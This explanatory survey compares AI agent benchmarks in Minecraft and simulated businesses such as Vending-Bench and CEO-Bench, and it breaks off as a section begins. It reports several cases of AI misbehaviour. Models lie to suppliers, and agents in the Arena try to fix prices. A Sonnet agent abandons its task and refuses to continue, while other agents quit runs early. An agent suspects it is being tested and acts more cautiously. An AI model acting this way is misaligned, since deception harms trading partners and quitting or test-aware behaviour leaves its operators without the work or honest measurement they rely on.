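The main contest limited practice to 8 million frames, about 110 hours of play or 444 full-length runs under the 2021 time limit. The organizers retrained each finalist's agent from scratch to enforce this limit. Teams could also use recordings of human play. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and Hofmann, 2019) announced these recordings, which contain more than 60 million steps. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first contest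 received 662 submissions and that none obtained a diamond. The winner scored 61.61. The best valid score was 39.55 in 2020 and 76.97 in 2021, still less than the 99 points an agent would get by making a stone pickaxe in every run and then stopping.

In 2021 the organizers added an easier track, where teams could write behaviour by hand and train for as long as they liked. The winning team designed 20 useful actions and trained its agent on about 2.5 billion frames, roughly 300 times the main contest's limit. The agent found 21 diamonds in 100 runs, which earned a third of its score of 645.55. The runner-up wrote rules for everything except chopping trees and found a diamond in 10% of its runs.

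Kanervisto and colleagues explain that rules helped so much because they can handle steps for which a learning program has few examples. An agent needs to craft a wooden pickaxe only once per run, for instance, and a programmer can handle that with a single if-then statement. Finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program but easier to learn.

### Learning from videos, practice and recordings

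In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent at OpenAI to play Minecraft with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. They paid people to play while software recorded their key presses, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that works out a player's actions from video. The network labelled about 70,000 hours of gameplay videos from the web, and the agent learned to imitate them. The agent then practised for about 1.3 million ten-minute runs, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

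The agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of runs, found a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for human players with the same goal and time limit were 57%, 15% and 12%. If the test had ended at the first diamond, the agent would have scored at least as well as the humans. But a diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, and about four in five of the humans who found one diamond went on to make the pickaxe, compared with about one in eight for the agent.

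*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which used no human data. It learns a model that predicts what will happen next in the game, and improves by practising inside those predictions. Every DreamerV3 agent that the researchers trained in Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. This result differs in kind from VPT's, because 100 million steps contain at least 2,700 runs, and an agent counted as successful if it found a diamond in any one of them.

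Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside its own world model, never in the real game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, and it used about a hundredth of VPT's data. VPT had already found diamonds three years earlier, so Dreamer 4's achievement was obtaining them under these conditions.

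### Voyager's count of new items

Wang and colleagues gave their agent, Voyager, no fixed goal. They had GPT-4 choose the agent's tasks and instructed it to discover as many diverse things as possible. GPT-4 also wrote a JavaScript program for each task and revised it after errors. Once a separate instance of GPT-4 judged the task complete, Voyager saved the program in a library for later use. The researchers ran Voyager three times, with 160 rounds of prompting per run, and measured three things.

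Voyager obtained an average of 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, a popular program of the time that breaks a goal into subtasks. It also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents and moved through the tool tiers faster. On average, it made a wooden tool after 6 rounds, a stone tool after 11 and an iron tool after 21. Only one of the three runs produced a diamond tool, after 102 rounds.

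AutoGPT took 92 rounds to make a wooden tool, so Voyager was about 15 times as fast. But AutoGPT's figure has a spread of 72 rounds over only three runs, so the true ratio could be very different.

### Why the results don't form one ranking

All five of these systems obtained diamonds, under very different conditions.

| System | Sees and acts through | Learned from | Length of a run | Diamonds |
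|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL easier-track winner (2021) | Small image and inventory; 20 designed actions | 2.5 billion frames of play | 15 minutes | 21 of 100 runs |
| VPT (2022) | Screen; mouse and keyboard | 70,000 hours of video, then 1.3 million runs | 10 minutes | Almost 20% of runs |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Screen and inventory; simplified actions | 100 million steps of play | 30 minutes | Every trained agent, at least once |
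| Voyager (2023) | Text; JavaScript programs | No training beyond GPT-4's | 160 rounds of prompting | 1 of 3 runs |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Screen; mouse and keyboard | 2,500 hours of recorded play | 60 minutes | First from recordings alone |

An agent's results depend heavily on how it controls the game. With a mouse and keyboard, chopping one log means holding the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that presses the button at random half the time has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, and one that presses it 95% of the time has about a 5% chance. DreamerV3 therefore played with a setting that makes blocks break faster. Voyager avoided the problem because its programs call functions from Mineflayer, a library for controlling Minecraft characters, and one line of code can find and mine a block.

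Another difference is that death ended the run in MineRL and for DreamerV3, whereas Voyager respawned nearby with everything it had been carrying. Wang and colleagues chose not to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen, and the table supports that choice.

### What a count of new items measures

The count gives each item one point, but only some items are good evidence of skill. An agent that has an iron pickaxe must have completed the earlier steps, unless it found the pickaxe in a chest. Other items, such as dirt or a lily pad, mostly show where the agent has walked.

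The count measures breadth, and it may not reflect large differences in how far along the tech tree an agent got. According to the item lists that Wang and colleagues published, Voyager found 63, 58 and 67 items in its three runs, and only the last run included a diamond. The diamond and the diamond sword added two to that total, as much as sand and gravel did. AutoGPT found only 22 items in its second run, but these included an iron pickaxe, as did the items from the Voyager run that found 63.

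An agent could also raise its count by making trivial variants, though Voyager did little of this. If items that differ only in wood type or wool colour were counted once, its totals would be 61, 58 and 63. But Voyager's code lists seven kinds of wood, and each has its own planks, slab, button, door and fence. An agent that collected all seven could add 35 items with almost no new skill. Iron gear can raise the count in a similar way, and eight of the 63 items in Voyager's first run were iron tools or armour. An evaluator could prevent much of this by grouping variants before counting.

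The count also flattens as easy items run out. Suppose there are 60 easy items, each with a 5% chance of turning up per attempt, and 60 hard ones with a 0.1% chance. An agent would find about 65 items in its first 100 attempts and only 5 or 6 more in the next 100, with no change in its ability. A flat curve can therefore mean that the agent has stopped learning or that the remaining items are rare. Voyager's count levelled off in the later rounds when it ran without its library of programs, which suggests that the library helped it reach harder items.

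Voyager was far from discovering every item in Minecraft. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) puts the number of crafting recipes at more than 379, and many items need no recipe.

Distance is a weaker measure than the item count. The researchers measured it by the smallest circle that encloses each route, so an agent that walks in a straight line scores higher than one that carefully explores a cave near its starting point. An ocean next to the starting point could also limit how far a capable agent travels.

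### From the diamond to the dragon

After obtaining a diamond, the usual next goal is to kill the Ender Dragon. The player has to build a portal to the Nether, a dimension full of lava, and collect blaze rods and ender pearls. The player crafts these into Eyes of Ender, then uses them to find an underground stronghold and open its portal to the End, where the dragon lives. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (2023) presented an early language-model agent that could build a Nether portal.

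Agents have since killed the dragon. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents from Google DeepMind the standard Mineflayer library and a one-paragraph objective. The agents divided up the work in the game's chat and wrote 2,783 programs. Killing the dragon took them 27 hours and 14 minutes, and they died 605 times on the way. The model use cost about $520 at list prices.

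The team had iron tools, diamonds and a Nether portal within two hours. Entrants in the main MineRL contest failed to obtain a diamond, but the team needed less than a tenth of its total time to get one. A milestone count can make the diamond seem like a larger share of the task. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) uses 24 milestones for killing the dragon, and an agent that always stopped at the diamond would complete ten of them, for a score of 42%.

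The result comes from a single run on Easy difficulty, so it doesn't show how often such a team would succeed. Mineflayer revealed the dragon's internal state and blocks behind solid rock, and Gemini had already learned a great deal about Minecraft in training. Faldor and colleagues mention two earlier dragon kills by community projects. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level tools. The other took place in a known world on Peaceful difficulty.

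### LiveCraft and the effect of the interface

*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November 2026, is the closest thing to a successor to the MineRL contests. Its ten-hour run starts from nothing, aims for the dragon and has 76 checkpoints. It also has eight shorter stages that start from prepared worlds, including one that provides equipment and a lit Nether portal. An agent can therefore attempt a late step without first succeeding at all the earlier ones, which removes much of the multiplication problem. Another 70 maps made by players test skills such as jumping between platforms and solving mazes.

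The researchers tested the same models with three interfaces. With the screen interface, an agent sees screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. Basic tools give it text descriptions and simple commands, such as mining a block. Macro tools add routines that find paths, gather materials in bulk and fight the dragon. The table gives scores out of 100 for games run in real time.

| Interface | Claude Opus 5.5, stages | GPT-6 Astra, stages | Claude Opus 5.5, ten-hour run | GPT-6 Astra, ten-hour run |
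|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 30.3 | 11.5 | 32.9 | 1.3 |
| Basic tools | 51.2 | 28.6 | 48.7 | 7.9 |
| Macro tools | 98.9 | 80.6 | 89.5 | 78.9 |

The interface matters more than the choice between these two models. With macro tools, Opus 5.5 nearly completes the stages, but much of that success is due to the people who wrote the routines. On 20 of the player-made maps, for which the routines were not designed, it scored only 39.6 with the same tools. In the ten-hour run, Opus 5.5 killed the dragon once, using macro tools and with the game paused while it was thinking. No other attempt in the study killed the dragon, including those played from the screen.

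GPT-6 Astra scored low partly because it stopped early. With the screen interface, it ended all 16 of its stage runs itself, leaving most of the time unused. With basic tools, it stopped the ten-hour run after half an hour and scored 7.9. When the game paused while the model was thinking, it used the full ten hours and scored 43.4, within the range of the other three models.

Small score differences in LiveCraft mean little because each agent had only one run per task in each setting. For example, Opus 5.5's stage score with macro tools was 98.9 without pausing and 94.1 with it. This difference is probably due to chance, since pausing should make the game easier.

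## Vending-Bench: a year of running a simulated vending machine

Money is the obvious measure of success for a simulated business, so researchers don't have to decide which items count as achievements, as they did in Minecraft. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, published the first version of Vending-Bench in February 2025.

### How the 2025 version works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots, six for small products and six for large ones. It has to find suppliers, order stock, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

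The agent orders products by email, using a search engine to find wholesalers. If a wholesaler is a real company, the simulator looks up facts about it, and OpenAI's GPT-4o uses them to write a reply. To place an order, the agent has to give the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets an email about the delivery.

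The agent delegates physical jobs, such as stocking the machine or emptying its cash box, by writing plain-text instructions to a second agent that stands in for a human worker. Each tool call moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, so it has to write down anything it will need later.

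### One day's sales

The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o picks three values, which the simulator stores and reuses:

- **Base sales** are the number of units that sell on an ordinary day at the normal price.
- **The reference price** is that normal price.
- **Price elasticity** is how strongly sales react to the price. With an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 10% cuts sales by 15%.

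Backlund and Petersson give no typical values, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a can of cola has base sales of 8, a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −1.5, and the agent charges $2.50 on a sunny Saturday in June.

1. The price is 25% above the reference price, so sales fall by 1.5 × 25% = 37.5%, from 8 cans to 5.
2. The simulator multiplies this by factors for the day of the week (say 1.3), the month (1.2) and the weather (1.1), which gives 8.58 cans.
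3. Another factor rewards a good variety of products and penalizes too many, by up to 50%. A slightly overcrowded machine might get 0.9, which leaves 7.7 cans.
4. Random noise takes off another 0.4, and the simulator rounds the result to 7.
5. The machine can't sell more than it holds. If the agent had stocked only five cans, it would sell five.

If each can costs $1.00 wholesale, the agent makes $10.50 on cola that day. At $2.00 it would have sold 12 cans and made $12.00. Without noise and rounding, the best price is about $2.17, but it brings in only 2% more profit than $2.00. An agent that tries a few prices and keeps records can therefore get close to the best price without knowing the formula. Forgetting to restock loses far more money than setting a slightly wrong price, because an empty slot sells nothing.

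### The first results

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. The score was net worth. The one human player knew nothing about the task beforehand and used the same tools as the models through a chat interface. The table shows some of the results.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Average day when sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 102 |
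| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 65 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked how many units of each product were left and how fast each product sold. It also found that sales rise on weekends, which the human never noticed. GPT-4o mini sold more units than the human but charged too little to make much money.

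Sonnet's average score was more than two and a half times the human's, but its runs covered more simulated days. The models were limited to 2,000 messages and the human to five hours, in which the human got through 67 days. Sonnet's sales lasted 102 days on average, or about 82% of a run, so its runs must have averaged roughly 124 days. Sonnet therefore made a profit of about $14 a day and the human about $5, which reduces Sonnet's lead in profit from five times to less than three. Even the daily figures may overstate Sonnet's advantage, since a business should earn more per day once its owner has found good suppliers and knows what sells.

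The scoring also favoured Sonnet because it counted unsold stock at the price paid for it. In the run with its highest net worth, Sonnet often ordered new products when the machine ran low instead of using what was in storage, so its stock kept growing. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. Backlund and Petersson judged the human to be about level with Sonnet on cash alone.

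### A run that collapsed

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong after Sonnet misjudged when a delivery would arrive. It had ordered stock and received an email with the expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it told the second agent to fill the machine, but the goods weren't there yet, since deliveries can come later in the day.

Sonnet instead searched for emergency contacts and wrote to an executive team that did not exist. It also assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. It then announced that it was closing the business. The simulator has no option to close, so it kept charging $2 a day, and Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the program prompted Sonnet to carry on, it replied, "The business is dead, and this is now solely a law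 enforcement matter." It sold nothing. In one of its last messages, Sonnet gave its remaining money as $476, so this run probably produced the lowest Sonnet score in the table.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The models rarely recovered, but in one run Gemini 2.0 Flash started selling again after hundreds of useless messages, when it identified the date on a delivery email.

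The evidence suggests that limited memory doesn't explain why sales stopped. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled up, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a longer stretch of its history to read.

### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

Andon Labs released a second version in late 2025. Every run now lasts a year unless the agent goes bankrupt, so all surviving agents have the same time to earn money. The daily fee adds up to $730 over the year, which is more than the starting money, so an agent that does nothing goes bankrupt.

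Under the current instructions, only the agent's bank balance counts, so a full storage room no longer raises the score as it did for Sonnet. This adds a small planning problem, because the agent should run down its stock in the last weeks. Card payments reach the account within a day, but cash counts only after the agent has had it collected from the machine.

Andon Labs also made the business harder, drawing on its experience with real vending machines:

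- Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, by quoting absurd prices or by offering one thing and delivering another. Honest ones also charge as much as they can get, so the agent has to negotiate.
- Deliveries can arrive late, and a reliable supplier can go out of business.
- Customers can write at any time to demand a refund.

In return, agents got better tools for notes and reminders. The runs are much longer than those in most other agent tests. According to a slide from an Andon Labs talk published by the conference organizer AI Engineer, a run takes 2,000 turns, compared with 75 for a typical Terminal-Bench task and 175 for a hard one.

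Outsiders can't easily check the scores. In May 2026, elizaOS, an agent software project, found that Andon Labs had not published the code for the task itself, so it wrote its own version from the 2025 paper. Results from such a copy can't be compared with the official leaderboard.

### From $5,478 to $16,484

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached $8,018, and Opus 4.7 reached $10,937. Opus 5 held the record by early August 2026 with $11,182. GPT-6 Astra raised it to $15,515 in September, nearly triple the leading score of about ten months earlier.

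Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the record-setting models, which rises by $822 a month. The fit is close, but the individual gains were uneven. Opus 5 raised the record by only $245, while GPT-6 Astra raised it by $4,333. Andon Labs also fitted a line for Chinese models, which were about 111 days behind Western ones in September. That line rises faster, by $1,047 a month, and the two would cross in October 2027 if both trends continued. This projection is uncertain because a single model can raise the record by as much as the trend line rises in five months.

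The newest standings come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short report dated 15 November from a Chinese technology outlet. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had $16,484.21, ahead of GPT-6 Astra but only about a quarter of the $63,000 estimate for a strong human strategy. Claude Fable 5.2 was in 12th place with $9,628.48. 新智元 gives no figure for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Rankings that differ from general ability

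Fable 5.2's low place is surprising because the model leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests, with a score of 65 (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59 on the same index (Aleinikov, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Review*) but earned 71% more than Fable 5.2 in the vending business.

Earlier Fable models had done poorly too. In a chart from the Andon Labs talk, Fable 5 finishes behind GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists Fable 5.1 at $5,422, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had made in late 2025. It also covers the three models in its title, which Andon Labs ran six times each in September.

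| Model | Average balance | Date of the figure | API cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November 2026 | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September 2026 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September 2026 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | September 2026 | not given |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September 2026 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November 2026 | not given |
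| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | September 2026 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September 2026 | $476 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | September 2026 | not given |

Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than its predecessor, Opus 5. This could easily be chance, since the leaderboard lists a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5's average. Fable 5.1 earned another $3,800 less than Opus 5.5, which is harder to explain by chance.

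Purchase prices are probably a large part of the explanation. Andon Labs found that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices. It also haggled weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods.

In the cola example, if a can costs $1.40 instead of $1.00, the best selling price rises to about $2.37 and the maximum profit falls by 31%. By comparison, setting the selling price at $2.00 instead of the ideal $2.17 reduced profit by only 2%. Buying well therefore affects the result much more than fine-tuning the selling price, at least with these invented numbers. A mathematics or programming test would reveal little about how a model haggles.

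Andon Labs also found that Fable 5.2 had trouble keeping track of things, and that its caution explained only part of its low score. The model recognized the simulation as a test and suspected that some of its trading partners were fake, which may have made it more cautious.

Some models lied to suppliers to get lower prices, but GPT-6 Astra earned a high score without ever doing so.

### Score and cost

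A simulated year of *Vending-Bench 2* costs $810 in API fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which gets 93% of Astra's score. Opus 5.5 costs more than four times as much as GPT-6 Sol and earns 36% less, so more expensive models do not reliably perform better.

Subtracting these fees from the final balances would leave Astra with $14,705 and GPT-6 Sol with $14,324. Astra's lead would shrink from $1,087 to $381, which is practically a tie given how much the scores vary. The comparison is rough because Andon Labs calculates the fees from list prices, without the discounts that providers give for repeated input.

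The fees also limit how precisely anyone can measure a score. Five runs with Astra cost about $4,050, which would pay for almost 39 runs with GPT-6 Sol.

### The Arena

In *Vending-Bench Arena*, several agents run their own machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and work together, but each gets its own score. Rivals can undercut an agent's prices, so a plan that works well without competitors may fail. Some agents responded by trying to fix prices with their rivals.

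In September, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, ahead of Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. Compared with their solo runs, the averages were 27% lower for GPT-6 Sol, 25% lower for Grok 4.7 and 12% lower for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 had trailed Grok 4.7 by $1,302 in the solo runs, but with only four Arena games, the change of order may be due to chance. Arena scores also depend on who else is playing, so balances from different groups of agents can't be compared.

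Some news reports have confused the two versions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both describe Opus 5's record of $11,182 as the result of a competition with other models, but Andon Labs lists it among the solo results. TechRepublic's article also mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won in the Arena, which suggests that Opus 5 did not set its record there.

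## CEO-Bench and other simulated companies

*CEO-Bench*, which Chen and colleagues at Princeton University published in June 2026, simulates a software start-up that sells subscriptions to an online product. Running the company involves more decisions than running a vending machine. The results also take longer to appear, whereas a vending machine's owner notices most mistakes within days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is its cash after 500 simulated days. If its cash ever falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy.

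The agent manages the company by writing Python programs that call 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising and starting research projects. It can also search 19 database tables of orders, subscriptions, support tickets and other records. It can take any number of actions in a simulated week before moving on to the next.

### Where the money comes from, and why feedback is late

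The simulator updates the company's cash every day:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscription payments + income from in-product ads − costs

The costs include servers, customer support, product development, research and advertising. Customers pay once every 30 days, so the company usually spends money on them well before they pay.

The 26 customer groups differ in how much they will pay and how good a product they expect. Each customer has a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. As an invented example, a customer who requires a quality of 50 at $20 a month and 70 at $30 would subscribe to a product of quality 60 at $20 but not at $30. If a competitor then launches a better product that raises the customer's minimum by 15 points, the customer requires 65 even at $20 and cancels on the next billing day. The agent can't see these minimums or how satisfied customers are, so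 it has to infer both from cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network.

A bad decision can look good for weeks. Suppose the agent cuts spending on customer support on day 100:

1. Costs fall the same day.
2. Unsolved problems pile up and make the product seem worse. Satisfaction falls gradually because the simulator averages it over time.
3. Customers reconsider their subscriptions only on their billing days, up to 30 days later.
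4. Cancellations damage the company's reputation. New customer numbers depend on reputation, so the same advertising now brings in fewer people.

Good investments can look like losses for the same reason. In the best run by Claude Fable 5, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million. An agent that cut spending whenever its balance fell would probably have stopped investing too early.

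### Results for 16 models

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Cash after best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
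| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |

Only the top three models finished any run above $1 million, and none matched the rule-based baseline's $15.8 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Chen and colleagues tuned the baseline's settings in advance, and the baseline always advertises on the best channel for its chosen customers, which it looks up in a table that the agents can't see. Still, the baseline does no market research, offers no discounts and never negotiates with business customers, so an agent could do well with only a few of the tools.

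These results come from a July revision, and the ranking differs from June's. In the June abstract by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the only models to finish above $1 million. In the July results, GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point but ended its best run with $33,260.

Chen and colleagues noted on their June project page that one of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 sometimes replaced it after refusals in the other two. If the July figures come from the same runs, Opus 4.8 contributed to Fable 5's top score.

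The July results are the latest, so they don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### How the strongest agents ran the company

The three profitable agents used different strategies. Opus 4.8 signed up many customers early, became more passive once it had a cash reserve, and had no customers left by the middle of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster, then let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the final week and was still revising its plans late in the run.

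The score counts only cash, so GPT-5.6 Sol's company came second despite having no customers for the last 80 days. A buyer would pay little more for such a company than its bank balance.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were also better at finding the most effective advertising channels and predicting how much cash they would have in four weeks. But Chen and colleagues compared them on these measures with only three weak models, all of which went bankrupt in every run, so it is hard to tell which of these skills explain the better results.

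Fable 5 put 88% of its development budget into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. That probably helped, because competitors copy targeted improvements more slowly than general ones. Removing competition from the simulation made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Chen and colleagues also tried a 50-day version, and again no model finished above its starting cash. They take this as a sign that models are weak at short-term goals too. But Fable 5's most successful company was still far below $1 million on day 30, so it is unclear whether any good strategy could break even in 50 days.

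### Equations or a language model

Equations determine almost everything that happens in *CEO-Bench*. Chen and colleagues chose this design to avoid a weakness of *Vending-Bench*, where a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. An agent might get a discount by promising huge orders it never places, so its score would partly measure how easily it can fool another model.

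Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, add that prices set by a language model vary from run to run, so two agents may face different suppliers by chance. Their benchmark, from Alibaba's Qwen team, combines the two approaches by using fixed rules to set every price and decide whether a supplier accepts an offer, and a language model only to put the decision into words. In one example, a supplier quotes ¥149.81 for an item that the agent can resell for about ¥200. The supplier will not go below its hidden minimum of ¥101.27, whatever the agent argues. The agent's bargaining still affects the price, because the supplier becomes firmer if the agent raises its offers quickly.

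Fixed rules make the test fairer, but they leave out much of what happens in a real negotiation. When a business customer in *CEO-Bench* rejects a price, its counter-offers rise by a formula toward the most it would pay, regardless of the agent's arguments. A real manager might win the deal by offering a new feature or a long-term partnership. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in product design. They represent the product only by a quality score because they found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing it.

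A third approach lets language models negotiate freely but gives each one a business to protect. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two shops over 90 days. The tested model runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms, including the rival roaster. A farmer that sells too cheaply lowers its own profit, so it has a reason to resist a bad offer.

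Negotiation made a large difference. When Sonnet 5.5 played the tested roaster, it offered farmers on average 15% less than they asked, while the other models offered 2–9% less. Farmers rejected more of its offers but also lowered their prices, and it paid about $4 per kilogram of green coffee instead of $5–7. However, scores now depend on which model runs the other firms, so they are comparable only if that model stays the same.

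### Newer models against simple rules

*CoffeeBench* provides two baselines for judging a model's profit. A roaster that does nothing loses $2,806 in fixed costs and spoiled stock, and one that follows simple rules earns $3,163 on average. The table shows each model's average profit over three runs, from November 2026.

| Roaster | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 |
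| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 |
| Simple rules | $3,163 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 |
| Doing nothing | −$2,806 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash lost a little money but still did about $2,600 better than a roaster that did nothing. *CEO-Bench* has no do-nothing baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of a surviving company's loss came from bad decisions.

Five of the eight models in *CoffeeBench* earned more than the simple rules, but the rules' profit varied by about $3,500 between runs. Only Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are clearly ahead of the rules, and the gap between those two models is too small to rank them.

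*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a network of 20 vending machines over 180 days. GPT-6.1 Sol beat a rule-based baseline in all three runs, ending with 309,350 yuan on average, compared with the baseline's 210,970 yuan. The other four models fell short of the baseline in all 12 of their runs.

One of those four was Sonnet 5.5, which averaged only 103,040 yuan despite its lead in *CoffeeBench*. Its machines were empty on a quarter of machine-days. Purchase costs in *AutoVend* are fixed, so Sonnet 5.5 could not make up for this by bargaining.

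The baselines in *AutoVend* and *CoffeeBench* use only information the agents can also see, which makes them fairer than the baseline in *CEO-Bench*. The results suggest that the best models of late 2026 can beat simple rules in some simulated businesses, but whether they could do so in *CEO-Bench* is unknown.

### Profit and six other scores

*E-Commerce Bench* gives an agent ¥100,000 and a year to run up to four online shops. Fan and colleagues score the agent's final assets and, separately, six abilities: bargaining, avoiding fraud, keeping enough cash, earning a lot per tool call, setting prices that don't lead to returns, and learning from earlier purchases.

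GPT-5.6 Sol was the most profitable of 18 models, averaging ¥1,431,425 over five runs, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud and spent about 18% of its purchasing budget on dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 lost almost nothing to them and was also the best bargainer, yet it ended with only about ¥259,000. Many dishonest suppliers overcharge or deliver only part of an order, so an agent can still profit from what arrives.

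Late payments are a danger here too. Revenue from a sale stays locked for nine days after shipping, and the agent then has to withdraw it. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue became available.

### Survival before profit

*CEO-Bench* ranks models by their best runs, so GPT-5.6 Sol placed second despite two bankruptcies. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents run a supermarket for up to 180 days. For each model, the researchers select the run in which the store stayed open longest and use net worth only to break ties.

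Only two of seven models kept the store open for the full 180 days. The richer of the two, GPT-5.5, ended with a net worth of 24,351, less than the 30,000 it started with and less than a fifth of what an oracle policy with access to hidden data achieved. Four other models lasted 58 to 73 days, not much longer than the 50 days that a store could cover its daily rent of 600 from the starting money without buying or selling anything.

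Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, present EnterpriseArena, in which an agent is the finance chief of a lending company for 132 months. Each month it can do one of three things: bring the accounts up to date, try to raise money, or wait. A company that runs out of cash scores zero. Otherwise the score is:

score = 5 × revenue in the last year + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

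Under this formula, letting the business shrink to nothing before the end would be costly, unlike in *CEO-Bench*.

Only 16% of the runs by 11 models survived. Two experienced finance professionals also played, and both survived, with an average score of $152.2 million. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, averaged $78.8 million and survived four of its five runs. Those four runs averaged $98.5 million, still well below the professionals' average.

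Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy worsened. The professionals had built a large cash reserve in the first 20 months and updated the accounts in 94% of months. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of its months and never survived. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Two people are also a small sample for a human baseline.

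## Shops, start-ups and trading accounts run with real money

The simulated companies in *CEO-Bench* and similar tests sell to customers whose behavior is set by equations, or to other language models. Since 2025, a few companies have given agents real money to run shops, start-ups and trading accounts. The score is still a profit or a final balance, but it now depends on people who spend their own money.

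### An office shop at Anthropic

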